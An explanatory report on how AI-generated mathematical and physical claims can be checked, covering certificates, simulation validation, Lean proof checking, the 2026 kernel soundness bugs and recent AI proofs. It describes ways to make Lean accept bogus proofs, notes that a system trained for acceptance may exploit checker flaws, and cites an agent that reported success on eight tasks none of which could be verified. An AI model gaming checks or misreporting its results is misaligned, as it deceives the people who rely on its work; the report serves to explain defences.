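# Can AI-generated claims be validated where no experiment can test them? Proof, simulation and theory in mathematics, cosmology and particle physics

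## What does it mean to check a claim that no experiment can test?

Scientists check most claims about nature by working out what a claim implies and comparing that with a measurement. For some claims nobody can do this, or nobody has yet. No instrument measures whether a theorem about whole numbers holds. Nobody can rerun the history of the universe from a different start, and no accelerator comes near the energies at which some theories of gravity would differ from their rivals. Mathematicians and physicists still accept and reject such claims, using proofs, repeated calculations, comparisons between programs and whatever partial tests against data they can make.

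AI systems now produce claims of this sort, often without the material that a checker would need. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that do research with some independence, mostly in computing. The developers of 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. The volume of work is also growing. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics listing of the preprint server arXiv for January to August 2026, a third more than in the same months of 2025. They estimate that the total was about 12% higher than the trend in other fields would suggest. They attribute the excess to AI because of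 its timing and who was submitting, but the count alone cannot establish the cause.

### Four kinds of claim

A theorem states that a conclusion follows from axioms, and no measurement can test whether it does. Checking individual cases can refute a general statement about numbers but cannot prove it. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five are, but Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* recounts how Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that the sixth is not.

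The output of a simulation is a different sort of claim: given these equations and starting conditions, galaxies of roughly this size form in roughly these numbers. Nobody can experiment on the universe as a whole, since that would require setting up a second one, but astronomers routinely compare simulated galaxies with real ones. However, researchers tend to use simulations where they have little data for such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) summarises the work of the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who concludes that comparison with observation can never be the whole justification for a simulated result.

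Other claims are derived from an accepted theory. A physicist computes how often a certain particle decay should happen, or a chemist computes the hardness of a crystal that nobody has made. The theory has passed many tests, but this particular consequence of it hasn't been tested. Usually the experiment is possible and just hasn't been done yet, since someone could make the crystal and measure it.

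A theory is especially hard to check when it describes conditions that nobody can reach. Theories of quantum gravity, such as string theory, differ most clearly from their rivals at energies far beyond those of any machine engineers know how to build. Testing them directly is possible in principle, but not in practice for the foreseeable future. They might also have consequences at lower energies that experiments could test, so calling them "untestable" can be too strong.

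Much of cosmology and particle physics can be tested. Particle physicists collide protons, count what comes out and compare the counts with calculation. The Higgs boson was a theoretical proposal for decades before experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012. Cosmologists check their standard model against the radiation left over from the early universe, the proportions of the light elements and the way galaxies cluster. Some parts remain untested, such as the first instants after the Big Bang and physics at extreme energies, but more becomes testable as instruments improve.

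### Verification and validation

Engineers and simulation scientists distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a derivation or program follows from its stated assumptions or equations. Validation means checking that those assumptions or equations describe what they are meant to describe. A program can pass either check and fail the other. For example, it might solve the wrong equations correctly, or have a sign error in its implementation of the right ones.

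The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides verification of a simulation into two parts. Code verification checks whether the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification checks whether the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. The second part is necessary because a computer usually cannot solve continuous equations exactly, so it divides space and time into a grid and calculates the solution step by step. Where mathematicians have an exact solution for a simple case, programmers compare the output with it. Elsewhere, they make the grid progressively finer and check whether the answer converges, and how quickly. Validation relies mainly on comparison with observations, sometimes for one component of the simulation at a time.

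Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judged that people can do verification with high confidence and that validation is the bottleneck. In the best-known argument for why validation is hard, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) went further and held that nobody can ever show a model of a natural system to be true. They use "verify" in its dictionary sense of establishing truth and call the comparison of code with exact solutions "bench-marking", which can confuse a modern reader. Their main target is what engineers call validation.

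Oreskes and colleagues start from the difference between closed and open systems. Logic and mathematics are closed because people fix the meaning of every symbol, so nothing from outside can invalidate a correct deduction. For that reason, Oreskes and colleagues exempt formal proofs from their conclusion. A groundwater model is open because hydrologists know the permeability of the rock only where they have drilled, and they measure it on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks. The measurements themselves also rest on assumptions.

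So when the model disagrees with the data, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often cannot tell which assumption is wrong. Agreement is no easier to interpret, because a different model might have produced the same output, or two errors might have cancelled each other out. Inferring from the match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, a person promises to stay in and write if it rains. A visitor who finds her writing cannot conclude that it is raining, since she may have decided to write in fine weather.

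On this account, observations can confirm a model only by degree, and they confirm it more strongly when they are numerous and varied. The paper gives some evidence that a confirmed model can still be wrong, citing a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared the forecasts of groundwater models that had fitted past data with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately.

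The logic is sound, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every scientific hypothesis, including those with the best experimental support. It therefore gives no special reason to distrust simulations of the universe. It is a reason to check how many independent observations a model has been tested against and how easily someone could have adjusted the model to fit them. Many engineers reply that they only want a model good enough for a stated purpose, not a true one. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply in 1994 and objected that someone still has to decide what counts as good enough. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists still split between those who thought validation essential, those who thought it impossible, and those who thought a model could only be shown to be invalid.

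Winsberg also objects that the two jobs are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Modellers sometimes choose equations because a computer can handle them, or because an inaccuracy in the equations offsets an error that the grid introduces. They then can't validate the equations first and solve them afterwards, because they have tuned the equations and the method of solving them together and can only test the combination. This seems right for many large simulations. The distinction is still useful, because anyone who observes it when reporting a successful check has to say what they compared with what.

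### Certificates

Some claims come with a certificate, an object that lets anyone check the claim without having to trust or understand whoever produced it. The clearest example comes from the arithmetic of large numbers.

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed exponents p for which, he said, 2^p − 1 is prime. The list included 67. In the late nineteenth century the mathematician Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated otherwise, and that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite, meaning that smaller whole numbers multiply to give them. His method could reveal that a number was composite without revealing any factors, so he had none to show. Then, in October 1903, Frank Cole presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society. In it Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave the factors:

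2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

To find the factors, Cole used number theory to narrow down the possible divisors and sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers without success. He then looked for a way to write the number as one square minus another, which gives the factors at once. According to a famous story, he silently multiplied the two factors on the blackboard at the meeting and sat down to applause, and he later said that finding them had taken "three years of Sundays". Corry traces both details to the popular writer Eric Temple Bell and finds no support for them in the society's record.

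The equation is true regardless of this history. Anyone can check it by multiplying the factors by hand, and the product would be the same even if Cole had guessed them or got them from a source with a record of lying.

Without a certificate, readers of Lucas's announcement could not tell which of his claims was correct. He stated in the same book that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. He was right about the first, but R. E. Powers found in 1911 that the second is prime.

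Certificates are not always so short. Powers later showed in *On Mersenne's Numbers* that 2^107 − 1 is prime, using a test that Lucas had devised. The test starts with 3, then repeatedly squares the last term, subtracts 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. If a remainder of zero appears between the 53rd and the 106th term, the number is prime. Someone who has only this test can check the published claim, but must repeat the calculation on 33-digit numbers, which takes about as much work as the original.

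The same idea applies to AI. AlphaTensor, a system that searches for quicker ways to multiply tables of numbers, keeps a candidate only if the algebra works out exactly, so it doesn't matter how the system found it. The same is true of a proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Ding and colleagues count cases like these as the clearest successes of AI research because the results must pass a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. They contrast these cases with a 2025 audit of a research agent whose only safeguard against false claims was its written instructions. The agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but the auditor could not verify any of them.

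### Opacity

Where a result has no certificate, people fall back on examining how it was produced, but often they cannot follow the steps. This condition is called opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not know all of this. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process, and one mathematician may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to notice.

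Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and too long for any person or team to go through. The same name now covers three situations that need different remedies.

One case is a long computation whose rules people know. To test whether 2^127 − 1 is prime, Lucas moved pawns around a board of 127 by 127 squares according to a simple procedure, for somewhere between 170 and 300 hours by later estimates. He did this once and kept no lasting record of the intermediate positions. He trusted the method but could not rule out a slip, and Corry notes that he wrote only that he thought he had proved the number prime. A modern simulation presents the same problem on a much larger scale. It has too many steps for anyone to inspect them all, but people can check any particular step, run the whole simulation again, or write a second program from the same equations and compare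 the results.

The programmers of a trained neural network know its arithmetic and training procedure, but they did not write the rule by which it turns a picture of the sky into an estimate of how much matter the universe contains. Training produced that rule by gradually adjusting a large collection of numbers, and a person could trace every multiplication without being able to state the rule. Verification needs a written specification to compare the network with, and no such specification of the rule exists. Researchers therefore rely mostly on testing the network on cases with known answers, and whether those tests apply to a new case depends on whether it resembles the old ones.

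A language model can write out its reasoning in plain sentences, but a network produced those sentences too, and the steps they describe may not be the ones that led to the answer. If the text contains a complete argument, a reader can still judge it on its merits, as with Cole's factors. But if the text reports, for instance, that the system ran a simulation three times and got the same result, its value as evidence depends on whether the report is true.

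Some philosophers think opacity is not a serious problem. People rely on their eyesight and on other people's word without checking either, and Claus Beisbart, among others, has argued that they may trust computer simulations in the same way, on the assumption that the simulations work. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that trust in experts and methods does not so easily justify trust in the devices that experts build. People don't trust a particular mathematician merely because mathematics is reliable; the mathematician also needs a track record. Symons and Alvarado were writing about simulations, but their reply has more force for a new AI system, which may have little record on the kind of problem it is being used for.

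### Three questions to put to any claim

Verification checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and validation checks whether the premises are right. Neither covers a third question, whether the checked statement matches the claim being made, which is easy to forget once a check has succeeded.

A check may confirm only part of a claim. Multiplying the factors in Cole's equation proves that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Cole also held that it has exactly two prime factors, which the multiplication does not prove, because either factor might split further. It would be a mistake to treat the multiplication as confirming his whole claim. Oreskes and colleagues describe the same mistake in modelling. A programmer shows that the code reproduces an exact solution over some range of conditions, and the modeller then uses it outside that range, which is usually what the code was written for.

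The questions bear differently on the four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the premises right? | Does the checked statement match the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A correct proof settles it | Mathematicians stipulate the axioms | The formal wording must mean what the ordinary wording means |
| Output of a simulation | Known solutions, finer grids, a second program | Observations confirm them by degree | The check must cover the conditions in the claim |
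| Derivation within an accepted theory | Recalculation, limiting cases, conservation laws | Past experiments support the theory, though not every approximation | The computed quantity must be the one a laboratory would measure |
| Theory about an unreachable regime | Mathematical consistency | No direct test; physicists dispute what else counts | Consistency must not pass for evidence about nature |

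The same AI system may write both a claim in English and the formal statement or test program that a computer then checks, which can make it harder to judge whether the two versions match. The computer's check covers only the formal version, so someone who understands both has to compare them.

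## How does a proof checker work, and what can still go wrong?

Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, and AI companies have used it for their best-known computer-checked proofs of 2026. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking software. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) has developed it since 2023. When Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but in 2026 several people got Lean to accept proofs that were plainly wrong.

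### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers for 3 and text for "cat". Many languages reject a program that uses a value of one type where it needs another. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. To prove the statement, an author writes an expression, called a term, that has this type. This link between logic and programming is the Curry–Howard correspondence, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* sums up as relating propositions to types and proofs to programs.

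Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem `swap` and introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q (`Prop` is Lean's type of all statements). The second line is the assumption that p and q both hold, with `h` as the name of its proof. The third line is the conclusion, "q and p", and `:=` marks where the proof starts.

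The last line is the proof. A proof of "p and q" consists of a proof of p and a proof of q, so `h.right` extracts the proof of q and `h.left` extracts the proof of p. `And.intro` then joins them into a proof of "q and p". If `h.left` came first, Lean would reject the line, because `And.intro` needs a proof of q in that position.

Writing the terms for a long proof by hand is tedious, so an author can replace the last line with `by grind`, which runs a general search for a suitable term. Lean users call such procedures tactics. A tactic can be long and badly written, or can pass the problem to a language model, because it only proposes a term. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then works out the type of the finished term by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If the tactic made a mistake, the kernel should reject the term, so readers don't have to trust any step before this check.

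The kernel receives no information about who or what produced the proof. A proof that an AI system found by a method nobody can follow has to pass the same check as a professor's, so a Lean proof is a certificate in the same sense as Cole's two factors. Using one program to check the other isn't circular, because they work differently. As the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a language model is statistical, while the kernel applies rules literally. The kernel's check is how the FRO could vouch for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long for anyone to read.

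A proof's origin does matter to the person who runs the check, because a Lean file can contain programs as well as mathematics, and those programs run while Lean processes the file. The Lean reference manual therefore distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive, since a system trained to get proofs accepted may find a flaw in the checker more easily than a proof.

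### Four questions about a Lean proof

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on his Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask before believing a claim that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

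Buzzard shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem, using a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but anyone who tried to prove it would probably discover the mistake, since no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through and nothing looks wrong.

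Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't yet define every concept researchers use, so a formalizer often has to supply the missing definitions. Buzzard describes a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

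He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument is reasonable for errors that leave a group out. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, so that the real one was missing from the list, the classification would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the proof would still go through.

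Sometimes the code doesn't state the advertised theorem. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper.

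Compiling is a more mechanical test, but it isn't trivial. Lean and Mathlib change so quickly that code that works on one machine may fail on another. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks authors to supply a full project that records the version of everything it uses. It also tells them to make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem, since otherwise the build can succeed without checking that theorem. Size is another obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

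A reviewer can check whether the code proves exactly the intended statement with Comparator, the tool that the Lean manual recommends for possibly malicious proofs. Someone first writes the statement in a short challenge file, and Comparator compares that statement with the theorem in the much larger solution. According to the Lean project's description, a successful run guarantees that the two statements are the same, provided that certain conditions on the machine and the kernel hold. Anyone who wants to know what the solution proves then only has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

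A proof can also assume too much. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses at most three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related objects as the same object. If the list contains anything else, the code proves only that the theorem follows from the extra assumption. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, didn't rule out extra axioms, since an author might assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize. But he thought each one made a proof "twice as hard to trust".

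### Files that compile and prove nothing of interest

These lines compile without an error:

```
axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := bad
```

The first line adds `2 + 2 = 5` as an axiom named `bad`, and the second uses it as the proof. The kernel accepts this because `bad` has the type `2 + 2 = 5`. The axiom report lists `bad`, showing that the proof depends on it.

Now suppose the author deletes the axiom and instead defines a + b, earlier in the file, as one more than the ordinary sum. Under that definition 2 + 2 is 5, so Lean can prove it by calculation, and the axiom report is empty.

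Sonny built and tested both of these files and several others like them in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*. In the table, "rechecking" means running a kernel again on the stored proof, separately from the original build.

| What the file does | Does it compile? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Yes | The axiom report |
| Puts the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be | Yes, with a warning | The axiom report |
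| Switches off the kernel's check | Yes | Rechecking |
| Changes the meaning of + | Yes | Reading the definitions |
| States 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system that contains only 0 | Yes | Reading the statement |

The axiom report and rechecking address Buzzard's questions about what the code proves and whether the proof is valid. They catch the added axiom, the placeholder and the disabled check. The last two files contain valid proofs of true statements, so more checking cannot help. Sonny ran the independent kernel nanoda on both files, and it accepted them.

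Comparator catches the redefined plus sign only if someone trustworthy wrote the challenge file. If that file uses ordinary addition, the two statements differ and Comparator rejects the solution. But if the same AI system wrote both files and redefined the plus sign in both, the statements match and Comparator misses the change. A person still has to read the definitions, because the computer has only the code and cannot check it against what people mean by a word or symbol.

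An author can also hide the trick in inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem, as Rute mentions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can then be proved whatever its content. The Lean community's guide warns that someone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it without addressing the real problem.

Reading definitions does not require much skill in writing Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that once language models could write the code, about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his own research papers had been formalized correctly. But he already knew exactly what his theorems were supposed to state, an advantage that a reader of an unfamiliar AI-generated paper lacks.

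The axiom report can also catch much subtler tricks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that the security company Trail of Bits produced in September 2026, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited a mismatch between two ways Lean evaluates a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte slice at an enormously distant position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but its compiled version returned the entire text. Trail of Bits used these results to prove contradictory statements about the same slice, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

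The bogus proof passed because it used `native_decide`, a command that accepts the compiled program's answer without checking it, and not because of a fault in the kernel. Lean records this assumption as an extra axiom, which anyone could have seen by running `#print axioms`. The blue marks are enough for someone working honestly, but not for code from an unknown source, as this case shows.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

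A bug in the kernel is more serious, because even the axiom report can then look clean. On 22 July 2026 the FRO fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean release notes of that date, the bug allowed a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel to make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and the bug didn't affect people who used Comparator.

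Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have long believed this, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, which by design has no proof, and reported the bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

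The flaw concerned inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. A whole number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another whole number. Some definitions are nested, meaning that the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nesting by constructing an auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its components used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression in place of the parameter and use it to derive `False`.

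The part of Lean that normally turns source text into terms would have caught the bad expression, but the attack avoided it by using a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict such programs because the text-processing part of Lean is untrusted by design, and an attacker could bypass it anyway by writing the stored files directly. The kernel therefore has to be able to reject bad input on its own.

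More worryingly, the Collatz "disproof" also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the Rust programming language. Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but a separate bug kept it from verifying a type's name in a certain kind of expression, and the "disproof" put such an expression there. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's code was run against the older version. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

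Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence that Lean's kernel contains too much (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). In Isabelle and its relatives, the kernel has a few basic rules, and developers use them to build inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean puts inductive types in the kernel, so a mistake in implementing them can make the system inconsistent. Paulson also questioned the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, because he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a bad proof that a kernel had accepted.

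Paulson's argument about size is persuasive, and he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. New evidence weakened his argument about independent checkers within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of those it found. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, Paulson could still say that no independent checker had caught a false theorem in mathematicians' ordinary work. But the main worry for AI-generated proofs is an exploit, whether deliberate or accidental, and a second kernel would have stopped most of the known exploits.

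The Lean release notes of 10 August list the repairs, including fixes for five soundness bugs and one possible soundness bug. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could affect someone who used Comparator without an additional checker. The developers also added tests based on the exploit, made the kernel check more of its own assumptions, and set the online version of Comparator to run nanoda by default. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, after a wider search for kernel bugs.

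### Several kernels, and what people still have to trust

Lean's developers responded with more kernels and stricter isolation, which de Moura described in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A new command, `lake check`, first exports the project. The export lists definitions, statements and proof terms as data, and contains no programs that could interfere with the checking. A stripped-down version of the official kernel then reads the export. The whole process runs inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the machine.

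This prevents attacks that need a hostile program to run in the same process as the kernel, such as the one Hulin found. It would not have stopped the Collatz "disproof", because the bad definition was part of the exported data. For that kind of attack, the command has a stricter mode that checks the same proof with four more kernels.

Nanoda is one of them. Another is lean4lean, in which Mario Carneiro has formalized Lean's logic and is proving that a kernel implements it correctly. The proof was still unfinished in October. A second program is only useful if it is independent enough of the first. Lean4lean's code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. De Moura says that someone would have found the bug when trying to complete the part of the proof that covers inductive types.

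The new kernel con-leche already has such a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that every accepted definition and theorem corresponds to something true of ordinary mathematical sets. `False` has no such counterpart, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if set theory is consistent. An assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

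The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof. Even then, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if its own code also had a mistake in a part that the faulty proof covered. That combination is possible, but much less likely than a single mistake in a kernel that nobody has proved anything about.

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but a compiler turns that code into machine instructions, and the compiler might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels depend on different compilers and supporting software. If both accept a proof, compiler bugs could explain the result only if the two compilers made matching mistakes.

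Someone who runs all these checks still has to trust that the sandbox works and that the export matches the original project. At least one of the kernels must give the right answer on this proof, and the computer must run it correctly. Set theory must also be consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. These assumptions are reasonable, and most of them are far easier to test than an argument of several million lines. But no kernel can check whether the formal statement matches what people meant by it.

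Very large proofs are also harder to check by machine. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but one recent project has more than 50 million lines of code, and de Moura says the current method of using external kernels does not scale to developments of that size. Projects this large are also the ones people are least able to read.

Some specialists expect further problems. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Checking the proof with independent kernels reduces the risk from Lean bugs, but it can't detect a wrong statement.

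### Libraries of vetted definitions

The best protection against misstating a theorem is to state it using definitions that many people have already read. Mathlib contains over two million lines of curated code, including formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have compared with the originals. If someone who claims to have proved one of these uses Mathlib's version, a reader has almost nothing new to inspect. If the claim involves concepts that Mathlib lacks, such as the sporadic groups, the reader first has to understand thousands of lines of code.

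Libraries also save work on later proofs. At a Simons Foundation workshop in June 2025, participants finished formalizing the prime number theorem, a nearly 130-year-old result that describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that the value lay mostly in the definitions and intermediate results, which anyone can now reuse.

AI systems have begun to build libraries of formalized mathematics far faster than people did. In the TechCrunch article *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta reports that Axiom has formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Axiom's AI agents worked in parallel, chose many of their own tasks, and turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says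 algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics, so researchers who wanted to check new work in the field had little to build on.

A library like this provides some evidence that its definitions are correct. Thousands of theorems in the Stacks Project depend on one another, so a wrong definition of a basic object would probably make some later theorem false, and the agents would then be unable to prove it. An isolated theorem with definitions used nowhere else has much less of this protection. But the agents wrote both the formal theorems and the definitions, so a mistake that made both slightly weaker could go unnoticed.

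Axiom's in-house Lean expert taught the agents good style at the start, but that doesn't replace having mathematicians read each definition against the original text. Mathlib's maintainers did read their definitions, which is part of the reason Mathlib took years to reach about a sixth of the size of Axiom's code. A reader needs to check only the definitions, not the proofs. In Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, the definitions made up about one line in 45.

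## What did checking the AI proofs of 2026 involve?

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced solutions to several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. AI systems had found much of the reasoning. Outsiders could check some of these proofs far more thoroughly than others, largely because the material released differed from proof to proof.

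| Claim | What the authors released | Who had checked it | What was still unchecked in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluid under an outside force can break down (OpenAI, September) | A manuscript and a Lean proof | OpenAI, using its own model | The Clay Institute had not finished its review |
| Results on hundreds of problems (OpenAI, October) | 722 papers, fewer than half with Lean code | Individual readers, unevenly | Many of the Lean proofs, and most papers without code |
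| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, November) | 17 million lines of Lean | The Lean and Mathlib communities, and others | Some repeat runs; no person had read the whole argument |
| A fluid can break down with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | A 79-page paper without its data file | Nobody outside the team | A key numerical step |

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, with velocity u and pressure p, they are:

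∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the push from pressure differences, the friction inside the fluid (ν measures its viscosity) and any outside force f, such as stirring. The second equation is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed.

A blow-up, or singularity, occurs if the fluid starts out moving smoothly and its speed then grows without limit in a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, but for about 90 years mathematicians could not establish whether it always prevents a blow-up.

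The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. A proof of A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unbounded space for A and in a space that repeats periodically for B. A proof of C or D would show that the flow can break down in those two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed. A and C are not exact opposites, because a fluid might stay smooth without an outside force and break down only with one.

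On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

Allowing a force makes the problem easier, but a proof still has to keep the force smooth. Anyone can choose a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever is left over. Normally f then becomes infinite too, which shows only that an infinite force produces an infinite speed. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The smoothness of the force is also the first thing to check in the Lean statement. If the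 statement let the force become infinite along with the velocity, the theorem would be easy to prove and would not answer Clay's question.

On 1 September, OpenAI launched agents running an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They started on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and OpenAI moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, so the formal check added only about a fifth to the time. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's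 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The first outside assessments relied on the Lean proof. Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), wrote that the Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though he expected further scrutiny. Scientific American reported OpenAI's claim that Lean had certified the proof and added that this "all but guarantees its correctness". That overstated what the check showed, because OpenAI had run it on code its own model had written. Someone independent still has to read the formal statement and rerun the proof, which anyone with a large enough computer can do because OpenAI released the code.

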